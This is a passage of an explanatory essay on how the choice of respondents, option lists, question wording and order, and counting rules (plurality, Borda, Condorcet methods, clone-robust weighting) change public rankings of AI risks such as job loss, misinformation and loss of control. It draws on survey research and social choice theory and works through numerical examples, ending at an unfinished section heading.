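# How survey design shapes public rankings of AI risks, and how to ask soundly

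## What it means to ask the public to rank AI risks

A public ranking of AI risks orders the possible harms from artificial intelligence by how much they matter to people, based on their answers to a survey or similar exercise. Job losses, misinformation and humans losing control over AI systems are typical entries. The order partly reflects the public's views, but it also depends on who answered, what the organisers put on the list, what criterion they asked people to use and how they combined the answers. Elicitation is the whole procedure of asking people for their priorities, recording them and combining them.

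AI companies are among those who ask the public to rank AI risks. OpenAI was the "committed audience" for the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* exercise of June 2023; it had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. Over two weeks, a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI safety and submitted new ones. The project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, used this single ranking to advise companies to build evaluations (tests of how a model behaves) for overreliance on AI, watch the effects of their models after release, show that they enforce their usage policies and invest in public literacy about AI.

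In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) name Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as other companies that have tried public exercises on AI policy or on how models should behave. Governments and polling firms also ask the public about AI risks, for legislation or for a news story, and bodies that write technical standards consult stakeholders about which hazards to address. How much a flaw in the method matters depends on what the asker has promised to do with the answer. Ovadya and colleagues sort these promises into levels. At the lowest level of public involvement, the result only informs the authority in charge. At the next level, it takes effect unless that authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand, and above that it is binding. They warn against moving to a higher level with a poor process, because an organisation can end up bound to a badly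 made decision.

### The choices in every exercise

Anyone who asks the public to rank AI risks has to make several choices first. The examples of job loss, misinformation, and loss of control over AI are enough to show how each choice can matter.

A public ranking of AI risks depends partly on who answers. Translators may well put job loss first, while security researchers put loss of control first. The ranking also depends on what the organisers count as a risk. If they count only harms that have yet to happen, misinformation is excluded because it is already here. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, people completed a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that went on "I want to make sure...", so they could propose remedies as well as name harms. One headline finding was that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. If the list had included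 only harms, the top category would presumably have been misuse of language models, the highest-ranked category of risk, and that headline would also have been true.

A ranking also depends on the criterion used to compare the risks. The usual criteria are likelihood, severity, personal worry and priority for action, and a consistent person can order the risks differently on each. For example, she might think that misinformation is the most likely risk and loss of control the most severe, worry most about job loss, and want the government to start with misinformation because it could do something about it this year.

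The option set is the list of risks that respondents may choose among, rate or rank. A closed question offers only fixed answers, so if loss of control is not one of them, it cannot appear in the ranking. Organisers can also split an entry. If they replace misinformation with "fake news articles" and "fake news videos", the people who care about misinformation may divide between the two, leaving job loss ahead of both. Options so similar that respondents rank them next to each other are called clones.

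An open question lets people answer in their own words, but people forget things. In three studies by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), participants who had to list their objectives for a decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant to them, and they considered the forgotten ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. So people may care about a risk that nobody mentions. A wiki survey is a compromise, in which respondents vote on statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The organisers still have to write the statements it starts with.

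The wording and order of the risks can also affect how people rank them. "Loss of control over AI" and "AI systems ignoring human instructions" describe much the same thing, but may get different scores. People may also choose the first risk on the list more often just because it comes first. An order effect is a change in answers caused by what people heard or read earlier. Researchers usually test for one with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly give different respondents different versions of a question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a famous example from the Cold War. In one half of the sample, 37% were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. In the other half, which had first heard a question about letting American reporters into Russia, 73% were willing.

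Respondents can pick a single risk, score each one, rank them all, or make a series of pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two risks matters more each time. Someone who scores three risks nine out of ten has not put them in order, but pairwise comparisons would require her to.

Finally, the analyst combines the answers using an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many people's answers into one ranking. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 rank job loss first, misinformation second and loss of control third; 35 rank misinformation first, loss of control second and job loss third; and 25 rank loss of control first, misinformation second and job loss third. Job loss has the most first places, but it finishes last under the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a respondent ranks it above another option. Misinformation wins the Borda count and is also the Condorcet winner,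 the option that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons.

### Whether people have priorities before anyone asks

The effects of survey design would be only a technical nuisance if people already had a complete ranking of AI risks and researchers just had to record it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether people have such ready answers. In a 1991 article, *Value elicitation: is there anything in there?*, Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk and decisions, described two extremes. On the articulated values view, people already have an answer to almost any question a researcher might ask, and the researcher's task is to ask clearly enough to learn it. On the basic values view, people have firm preferences only about familiar things. For anything else, they have to work out an answer on the spot from their general values.

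*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they infer it from more basic values and look for cues, which may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. Few survey topics are less familiar than loss of control over AI. A respondent can care a great deal about safety and fairness but never have had reason to use those values to rank loss of control against job losses.

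Some of the best evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews a line of experiments that began with his work with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, while the other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players split about evenly when they chose between the bets. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Those players' choices and prices ranked the two bets in opposite orders.

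In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They used special incentives and had economists run the sessions, in case the presence of psychologists had made people behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which opinion polls offer.

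Slovic gives two main reasons why this happens. The first is that a feature of an option weighs more when it matches the form of the answer. A price is in money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards imprecisely. The second is that people making a straight choice lean on the most prominent attribute, which is easy to justify to themselves and others. In one problem about highway safety, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their numbers implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme.

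If people judge AI risks the way they judge road safety, pairwise comparisons should favor whichever risk is worse on the most prominent attribute. That attribute is probably loss of life, in which case loss of control would do better against job loss in a pairwise comparison than in a question about how much money to spend on each. This is a guess by analogy, but a split ballot could test it.

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman reached a similar conclusion from opinion polls. On two questions in a 1980 survey, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer when interviewers returned six months later, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman explain this with three axioms. First, most people hold opposing considerations (reasons for favouring one side) on most issues. Second, they answer by averaging over the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third,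 which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to be salient than old ones. In May, one teacher in their 1987 study wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, but in June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big. On this account, the teacher could have answered differently without changing any views, because different considerations came to mind in each interview.

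In the same study, some respondents talked through each issue before they answered, and about three-quarters of them showed some conflict or ambivalence. Others answered first and then reported what they had been thinking, and these remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.7. Zaller and Feldman concede that the correlation does not prove that the thoughts caused the answers, since people who have just given an answer may simply be defending it. If the theory is right, though, it poses a problem for surveys about AI risks, because someone who read about layoffs that morning will more readily think of job loss, and someone who answered ten questions about elections earlier in the questionnaire will more readily think of misinformation.

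Some of the scholars whom Zaller and Feldman criticise hold that people do have stable "true attitudes", and that answers vary because it is hard to map an attitude onto the vague language of a survey question. Survey researchers have also long believed that some opinions are crystallised, meaning firm enough that people give the same answer however an interviewer words the question. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, ran 110 experiments on question order and wording in five telephone surveys with a total of 4,414 respondents. Of 144 tests, 31 (22%) found a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about seven. After correction for the number of tests, the share fell to between 7% and 9%, and the effects were mostly small. Chen and colleagues add that researchers and editors may prefer to publish experiments that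 find an effect, which would make question effects look more common than they are.

Climate change had been in American politics for decades by then, so people were relatively likely to have stable opinions about it. AI is newer to most people, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that the values and preferences developers hope to align models with are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

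Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, makes a different objection, that people may hold real values even if they build their answers on the spot. A person can value the lives of wild animals and still struggle to say what preventing an oil spill is worth, because she does not know what a spill does to sea otters and has to guess, perhaps poorly.

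An older experiment suggests that both camps are partly right. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes how people judged the seriousness for society of a death from each of 34 causes, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost identical multiples, so the dollar values they implicitly put on a death differed by a factor of 100. But the pattern across causes was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Both groups put deaths from smoking and alcohol at the low end and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the high end. People had no dollar figure in mind, but they did seem to have something like a ranking.

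Researchers have to test whether a group's priorities on AI are settled, but the obvious test, checking whether answers are stable, is circular. If "crystallised" just means that answers are stable, crystallisation cannot explain why they are stable. Zaller and Feldman complained in 1992 that nobody had said how to measure the two separately. Researchers therefore need several kinds of evidence. They can interview the same people again, preferably more than once, because two interviews are not enough to distinguish a real change of mind from random variation. They can also let people talk and listen for whether they argue against their own answers.

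Researchers can also ask the same question in two forms within minutes of each other, before people's values have had time to change. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* relies on this reasoning. Its experiments used ten life values, which usually take years to change, so if a person's answers disagree within one session, the method is the likely cause. *Unpacking privacy* makes the same argument about personal data, and cites an earlier comparison in which an auction and a take-it-or-leave-it offer produced significantly different prices for people's information.

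### A changed question or an artefact

Two polls can rank AI risks differently without either being wrong. Suppose one asks which risk is most likely and the top answer is misinformation, while another asks which would be most severe and the top answer is loss of control. Because the polls asked different questions, it would be a misreading to report that the public changed its mind between them. The same applies when polls ask different groups, such as translators in one and the whole country in the other.

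Now suppose one poll asks everyone about severity, and loss of control ranks second when it is listed first and third when it is listed last. A risk's place on the list has no bearing on its severity, so the difference is an artefact, a change in the result caused by a feature of the procedure that ought not to matter. It is also an artefact if job loss comes first only after somebody splits misinformation into two items. Theories of rational choice have names for the conditions that fail in such cases. Slovic calls it description invariance when preferences do not depend on how someone describes the same options, and procedure invariance when they do not depend on the method of asking.

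Baron's definition of bias is wider and more useful here. A measure is biased if answers respond to something that should not affect them, or fail to respond to something that should. In one study Baron reports, people would pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the reduction was three times as large. If respondents rated job loss as equally severe whether the question mentioned one million jobs or ten million, the ranking would look stable, but only because they were not taking in the numbers. Sensitivity is how far a ranking moves when someone changes a defensible design choice, and whether it is a flaw therefore depends on the choice.

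What belongs in a survey also depends on its purpose. Gregory and colleagues give the example of a damaged habitat, where people's answers probably depend on whether nature or a careless chemical company did the damage. Designers should include that reaction if the survey is meant to predict a public vote on paying for repairs, but keep it out if the survey is meant to set legal compensation, where it is irrelevant. Similarly, distrust of AI companies might push loss of control up a ranking, which would help someone forecasting support for a law but mislead someone who wants to know how bad people think the outcome would be.

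Some choices don't fit neatly into either category, such as the form of the answer and the rule for combining answers. A score measures how much a risk worries someone, while a pairwise comparison shows only which of two risks worries her more, yet most readers would expect both to give the same order. The rule for combining answers cannot distort what anyone said, but it can change which risk ranks first, and choosing a rule is partly a decision about what is fair.

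The hardest choice to judge is whether added information biases respondents or informs them. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the money from a climate tax would go back to Americans through lower income taxes. Respondents who read it were arguably judging a different policy, and Chen and colleagues class the addition as a nontrivial change, unlike replacing "would" with "could". A sentence on how an AI system might escape human control raises the same difficulty. Leaving it out is no more neutral, because people will then base their answers on whatever films they have seen.

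One response is to give everybody balanced information and time to use it. A deliberative poll does this by surveying a random or matched sample before and after a briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research that gives this approach some support, in which people stated more stable preferences when prompted to reflect on trade-offs. Gregory and colleagues go further, arguing that designers of value surveys should work as architects who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

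Survey designers have a good deal of power over the ranking they get, though. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises this concern about the feedback that developers use to train AI models. Correcting people's answers for psychological quirks assumes that there are "true" values behind the quirks, and someone could abuse the correction to remove feedback that is merely inconvenient. A survey organiser may be tempted to do the same by dismissing a ranking as an artefact. The dismissal would be more convincing if the organiser had said which differences count as artefacts before seeing which risk came first.

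## How the counting rule changes the ranking

The counting rule can decide which risk comes first when the top risks are close, but it hardly matters when one is far ahead.

Suppose 100 people rank job loss (J), misinformation (M) and loss of control over AI (C) from most to least important.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | C | J | M |
| 18 | C | M | J |
| 18 | J | M | C |
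| 14 | J | C | M |
| 33 | M | J | C |

Each of the three risks comes first under at least one respectable rule.

### Rules for rankings

Plurality counts how many people rank each risk first. Loss of control wins with 35, ahead of misinformation with 33 and job loss with 32. Polls that ask for people's single biggest concern report this count, which leaves out lower rankings. Here, 51 of the 100 people put loss of control last, so it would lose a two-way vote against either of the other risks. Jean-Charles de Borda noticed in the 18th century that plurality can pick an option that would lose to every other option one-on-one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

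Some polls ask people to pick three concerns from a longer list. The top-three share of a risk x is

T(x) = (number of people with x among their first three) / n,

where n is the number of people. With only three risks on the list, every risk scores 100%, so the top-two share is more useful here. It is 82% for job loss, 69% for misinformation and 49% for loss of control. A first place and a second place count the same.

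For the remaining rules, write N(x, y) for the number of people who rank x above y. The Borda count is

B(x) = Σ N(x, y), summed over every other risk y.

With three risks, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Job loss beats misinformation on 49 rankings and loss of control on 65, so it scores 114. Misinformation scores 102 and loss of control 84. Job loss has the fewest first places, but only 18 people put it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring options that are widely acceptable over those with deep support, and notes the classic complaint that bland options beat distinctive ones. A risk that a third of the public considers catastrophic and half considers silly will do badly. Even a majority's first choice can lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment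 as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people like blue best, but red beats it by seven points to six.

A Condorcet method always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Misinformation beats both of the others by 51 to 49, so it wins. One such method, the Copeland rule, just counts the two-way contests that each risk wins. Another, the Kemeny method, scores whole orders rather than single risks:

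K(order) = Σ N(x, y), summed over every pair in which the order puts x above y.

The order with the highest score becomes the result. Putting misinformation first, job loss second and loss of control third scores 51 + 51 + 65 = 167. Swapping the first two gives 165, and the plurality order gives 135. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, credits H. P. Young with working out that Condorcet had proposed this rule, in a passage that had baffled readers for two centuries.

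| Rule | J | M | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 32 | 33 | 35 | C, M, J |
| Top-two share | 82% | 69% | 49% | J, M, C |
| Borda count | 114 | 102 | 84 | J, M, C |
| Two-way contests won | 1 | 2 | 0 | M, J, C |
| Kemeny | – | – | – | M, J, C |

Scholars still disagree about whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner should rank first, mainly because they disagree about whether margins of victory should count. Misinformation, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the other two risks by two votes. Job loss, the Borda winner, loses to misinformation by two votes but beats the third risk by thirty.

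### Rules for ratings

If people score each risk, say from 0 to 10, the analyst can take the mean rating, or the share of people whose rating reaches some threshold t:

Mean(x) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(x), summed over all people i

Share(x) = (number of people with rᵢ(x) ≥ t) / n

Here rᵢ(x) is person i's rating of risk x. The rankings don't determine either number. Suppose the 35 people who put loss of control first fear little else, and rate the three risks 10, 1 and 0, in order of rank. The other 65 worry about all three and rate them 7, 6 and 5. Loss of control then has the highest mean, at 6.9, against 4.4 for job loss and 4.3 for misinformation.

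The threshold share, which a headline might report as the percentage of people "seriously concerned" about a risk, depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. Everyone gives loss of control at least a 5, but only 65% do so for each of the other risks. At a threshold of 6, job loss leads with 65%, and loss of control drops to last with 49%. At 7, loss of control is first again, with 35%.

### Splitting a risk in two

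Now suppose the organisers replace misinformation with two narrower items, M1 and M2, and everyone ranks M1 directly above M2 in misinformation's old place, which makes the two items clones. The Borda count becomes 202 for M1, 163 for job loss, 133 for loss of control and 102 for M2. M1 is now first and M2 is last, although nobody has changed their mind.

M1 gains 100 points because all 100 people prefer it to M2, a preference that has no bearing on how much they worry about job loss. Job loss gains only 49 points from the addition of M2. If people had divided evenly between M1 and M2, each would have scored 152, and job loss would still have led. M1 overtakes job loss only when at least 62 of the 100 people prefer M1 to M2. Organisers should be especially wary of listing a vivid version of a risk alongside a dull one.

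Under plurality, splitting a risk hurts it. If loss of control becomes "AI systems that resist being shut down" and "AI systems that seek power", and its 35 supporters divide 18 to 17, misinformation comes first with 33 and job loss second with 32. Even if only three of the 35 preferred the second version, loss of control would lose first place. An organiser who describes one topic in more detail than the others may thus promote it or bury it, depending on the rule. (Splitting an item may also change how people think about it, which is a separate, psychological effect.)

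### Why pairwise votes behave like the Borda count

Many online platforms show people two statements at a time and score each statement by how often it wins, without ever asking for a ranking. Suppose all 100 people vote according to their rankings, and the platform chooses pairings uniformly at random. Job loss is paired with misinformation half the time and wins 49% of those votes. The other half of the time, it is paired with loss of control and wins 65%. Job loss therefore has an average win rate of 57%, compared with 51% for misinformation and 42% for loss of control.

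These are the Borda scores on a different scale. With m risks on the list, the average win rate is

W(x) = (1/(m − 1)) Σ N(x, y)/n = B(x) / (n(m − 1)),

and 114 divided by 200 is 57%. Pairwise platforms therefore inherit the Borda count's sensitivity to clones. After the split, M1 wins 67% of its votes and job loss 54%. On a wiki survey, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's in 2023, participants can add near-duplicates themselves without meaning any harm.

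Analysts often fit a statistical model instead of reporting raw win rates. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s and assumes that

P(x beats y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)).

The analyst then picks the scores that make the observed votes most likely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, this method gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which ranks items by how often they win. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each item's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Raising an item's score always raises its predicted win rate, so items with higher win rates must have higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that each item's score can be set independently, and that both items in each pair are drawn at random from the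 same pool.

The model, fitted to the 100 people, predicts that job loss would beat misinformation 54% of the time, but job loss actually wins only 49%. The prediction is too high because each risk has only one score, and the score for job loss also has to reflect its big win over loss of control. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the analyst first reduces each pair to its majority winner and then fits the model, the result follows the Copeland rule. In this example, that puts misinformation first.

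### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better rule that avoids these problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule based on rankings can have all of a short list of attractive properties. A profile, in this theory, is a complete set of individual rankings, one per person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their modern form:

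- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always an order from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever everyone else thinks.
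- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person orders x and y in one profile just as they do in another, the rule orders x and y the same way in both.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

The Borda count fails the last condition, independence. If 13 of the 33 people who rank misinformation first, job loss second and loss of control third swap their last two choices, job loss falls from 114 points to 101, and misinformation, still on 102, overtakes it. Yet none of the 13 has changed their mind about misinformation against job loss. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but fails social ordering. If three people rank the risks J, M, C; M, C, J; and C, J, M, then job loss beats misinformation, misinformation beats loss of control, and loss of control beats job loss, each by two votes to one.

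The independence condition assumes a fixed list, so strictly it does not cover adding or removing a risk, but the two problems are closely related. If the organisers delete loss of control from the original list, misinformation beats job loss under the Borda count by 51 to 49. Job loss had been ahead only because of the points it earned from being ranked above loss of control.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that behaves well on every possible set of rankings, but a particular set may cause no trouble. If people's views of AI risks lay along a single line from present harms to distant ones, and each person ranked the risks closest to their own position highest, there would always be a Condorcet winner (with an odd number of people, to avoid ties). Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies a list of desirable properties, including the Pareto and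 independence conditions, equal treatment of voters and options, and resistance to strategic voting. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the properties are compatible only when people's preferences are sufficiently well behaved.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to ratings. If each person's scores are fixed, the mean ratings of job loss and misinformation do not depend on any third risk. Arrow deliberately excluded this kind of information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who reports mean ratings assumes that he was wrong, or at least that a 7 from one person represents roughly the same level of worry as a 7 from another.

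### Tideman's test for clones

Nicolaus Tideman proposed a weaker requirement than Arrow's independence condition. He had exploited the problem himself at 12, when he ran for class treasurer against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more of the options, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the set or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever clones are on the ballot:

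1. A member of the set wins if and only if some member still wins after one of them drops out.
2. An option outside the set wins if and only if it also wins after any one clone drops out.

Plurality and the Borda count fail, as the splits above show, and so does the Kemeny method. In one of Tideman's examples, v beats x by 18 votes, x beats y by 16, and y beats v by 14. The Kemeny method overrides the weakest of these majorities, y over v, and puts v first. Adding one clone each of v and y creates four contests between a v and a y, but only two between a v and x and two between x and a y. The majorities for y over v now have the most combined weight, so y comes first.

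Some rules do pass, including the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. Among the 100 people, job loss is eliminated first, and misinformation then beats loss of control by 51 to 49. If loss of control had been split in two, the smaller half would have been eliminated first and its votes would have gone to the other half. But the alternative vote can fail to pick a Condorcet winner, and an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher. Tideman's own method, ranked pairs, avoids both faults. It accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would create a cycle. Certain ties still caused problems, which Zavist and Tideman (1989) fixed with a special tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*.

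These guarantees require every voter to rank the clones next to each other, which real people seldom do. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more options, neither the alternative vote nor ranked pairs keeps its guarantee once even a tiny share of voters separate the clones. He also looked at pairs of candidates in Scottish council elections that at least 80% of voters had ranked next to each other, and tested whether removing one changed the outcome. The alternative vote and ranked pairs passed this test for 94% of the pairs, compared with 84% for plurality and the Borda count.

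Another of Delemazure's datasets is closer to a survey on AI risks. It covers 2,581 groups of five people. Each person ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their group's opinions. The statements overlapped, and more than a third of the groups had a pair of perfect clones. For near-clones, the pass rates were 85% for the alternative vote, 83% for ranked pairs, 73% for plurality and 71% for the Borda count.

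### How often the rules disagree

The example of the 100 people is contrived, and in real elections the common rules usually pick the same winner. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter and colleagues, 2007) compared plurality, Borda and Condorcet in four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, and found that the three largely agreed. In the larger set of elections in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), Borda and plurality agreed the least of any two rules, but still chose the same winner 74% of the time. This seems to be mainly because most elections have a Condorcet winner and most rules tend to choose that candidate.

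This is less clear for surveys. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish ones, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free website where anyone can set up a vote. A survey of AI risks may well be more like the online polls, because it has a long list of overlapping items and no campaign to familiarise people with them.

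Reports on public priorities usually print the whole list, so it also matters whether counting rules agree on the order below the winner. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates how often they agree for three options when every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. Plurality and the Borda count share a winner 82% of the time but give the same full order only 56% of the time. In about a quarter of cases, then, they agree on the winner but order the other two options differently. Real opinion is more structured than this model assumes, so these percentages are not forecasts.

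Respondents also tend to leave rankings unfinished, so the analyst has to decide how to score the blanks. In elections, this choice usually doesn't change the winner. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compared five ways of scoring incomplete ballots under the Borda count, and all five produced the same winner in 384 of 421 elections.

### Clone-robust methods from AI alignment

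Clones can also affect how AI developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers from a model. The developer fits a scoring function to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Language models write many near-identical answers, so duplicates are hard to avoid. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under the standard fit, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can change the scores substantially, however close the two are.

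To solve this, they give more weight to more unusual answers. They treat answers as points in a space, where similar answers are close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. A clone therefore takes its weight mostly from the answer it copies. The scores then rank answers by their weighted win rate, Σ w(y)p(x, y), where w(y) is the weight of opponent y and p(x, y) is the share of votes that x wins against it.

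Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which a language model both wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the people judging them. With the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest once the data included clones. With the weighted method, the average scores for each topic hardly changed. They note that a single synthetic example does not show how common the problem is.

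For the 100 people, their method gives job loss and loss of control a weight of one third each and M1 and M2 one sixth each, and it counts an item's comparison with itself as half a win. Job loss scores 54.7% and loss of control 44.7%, as they would have before the split. But M1 still takes first place with 59.0%, up from misinformation's old score of 50.7%, because everyone prefers it to M2. The proof assumes that people value near-identical answers almost equally, so that votes between them divide about evenly. If the votes between M1 and M2 had divided evenly, both would have stayed at 50.7%.

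Someone also has to decide which items are similar, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to that decision. For AI risks, the decision is partly political. Software that compares wording might treat deepfake fraud and deepfake pornography as near-duplicates, though their victims would probably see them as different harms.

Another method, the maximal lottery, gives the options probabilities instead of scores, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it, on average, in majority comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability; if there is a cycle, the options in the cycle share it. Adding exact clones doesn't change the result, though adding near-clones can. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) develops a variant that also withstands "weaker clones", which are options no better than one already on the list, such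 as M2. The method suits a developer comparing models better than a government setting priorities. Among the 100 people, it would give misinformation all the probability, which leaves second place undecided between the other two risks.

### Giving some groups more weight

All the rules so far treat everyone equally. Voting theorists call this anonymity, meaning that only the number of people who gave each answer matters, and not who they were. An organiser may have good reason to abandon it and give more say to the people whom a risk would hit hardest. The general formula is

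S(x) = Σ w(g) S(x, g), summed over groups g,

where S(x, g) is the average score of risk x within group g and the weights w(g) add up to 1. If each weight is the group's share of the population, the result is the ordinary score for the whole population. Pollsters' usual corrections, for instance for having reached too few young people, aim at exactly that.

Suppose 20 of the 100 people work in jobs that AI is already replacing, and all 20 put job loss first. If they are weighted at 20%, their share of the population, job loss gets the fewest first choices. If the organiser raises their weight to 25%, job loss gets the most, with 36% against 33% for loss of control and 31% for misinformation. Job loss takes the lead at a weight just above 22%. At 25%, it also beats misinformation head-to-head by 52 to 48 and wins the Borda count, so a small change in weights makes three rules that disagreed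 pick the same winner.

The argument for such weights is that averaging can hide what some people want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that it may dilute a large subgroup's strong preferences and smooth away rare but important ones. The main difficulty is that each risk affects a different group. Translators and call-centre workers are easy to identify, but loss of control might affect everybody, and a group of everybody cannot get extra weight. Weighting by exposure therefore favours risks with identifiable victims. An organiser who doesn't want to choose a weight can publish each group's ranking separately, along with the weight at which the combined order would change.

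Another option is to keep the weights equal but combine the scores differently. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one outcome is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but multiplying the values instead of adding them favours the first outcome, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Group-aware consensus, which some public consultations use to find statements that every opinion group supports, follows similar logic. Such rules require data on how strongly people feel, which one pairwise vote per person cannot provide. The vote would split 50–50 whether the public was indifferent between two risks or bitterly divided over them. Under fairly mild assumptions, two votes from each person are enough to distinguish these cases.

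## Experiments on question order and wording

Two polls can list the same risks, use the same counting rule and still produce different rankings, because the order and wording of the questions affect the answers. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, called question order probably the "least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research". Researchers now have a fair idea of how these effects work but are much worse at predicting when one will occur.

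### How an earlier question changes a later answer

An earlier question can bring to mind considerations that people use in later answers, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found something similar with stories. People who named harms without reading anything first concentrated on health, loss of services and privacy. Those who had read stories named a wider range, and those who had also discussed them named the widest, including political harms that nobody else mentioned. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly distributed. The three groups scored 2.3, 2.9 and 3.7, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm.

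An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn, 2024) cites a split-ballot experiment by Schuman, Presser and Ludwig in which estimates of support for abortion varied by 15% depending on whether a question about specific circumstances came before the general one. Considering a grave circumstance first can make the ordinary case look weaker. Similarly, someone who has just rated human extinction might give job loss a five for severity instead of the eight she would have given it on its own.

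Finally, people like to be consistent. In the Cold War example, respondents who had already said that Russia should admit American reporters probably found it hard to deny communist reporters the same access.

These mechanisms can shift ratings in opposite directions. A question about extinction might raise the later rating for job loss by reminding people that AI is dangerous, or lower it by making job loss seem less serious by comparison, so it is hard to predict which way an AI survey will be biased.

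Large order effects are also less common than the famous examples suggest. Chen and colleagues varied question order in 58 of their climate experiments, and 14 produced a statistically significant effect, with an average change of 6 percentage points. Of the 75 tests in these experiments, only two or three remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A 6-point change is still enough to reorder risks that are 3 points apart.

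### Why the first item on a list has an advantage

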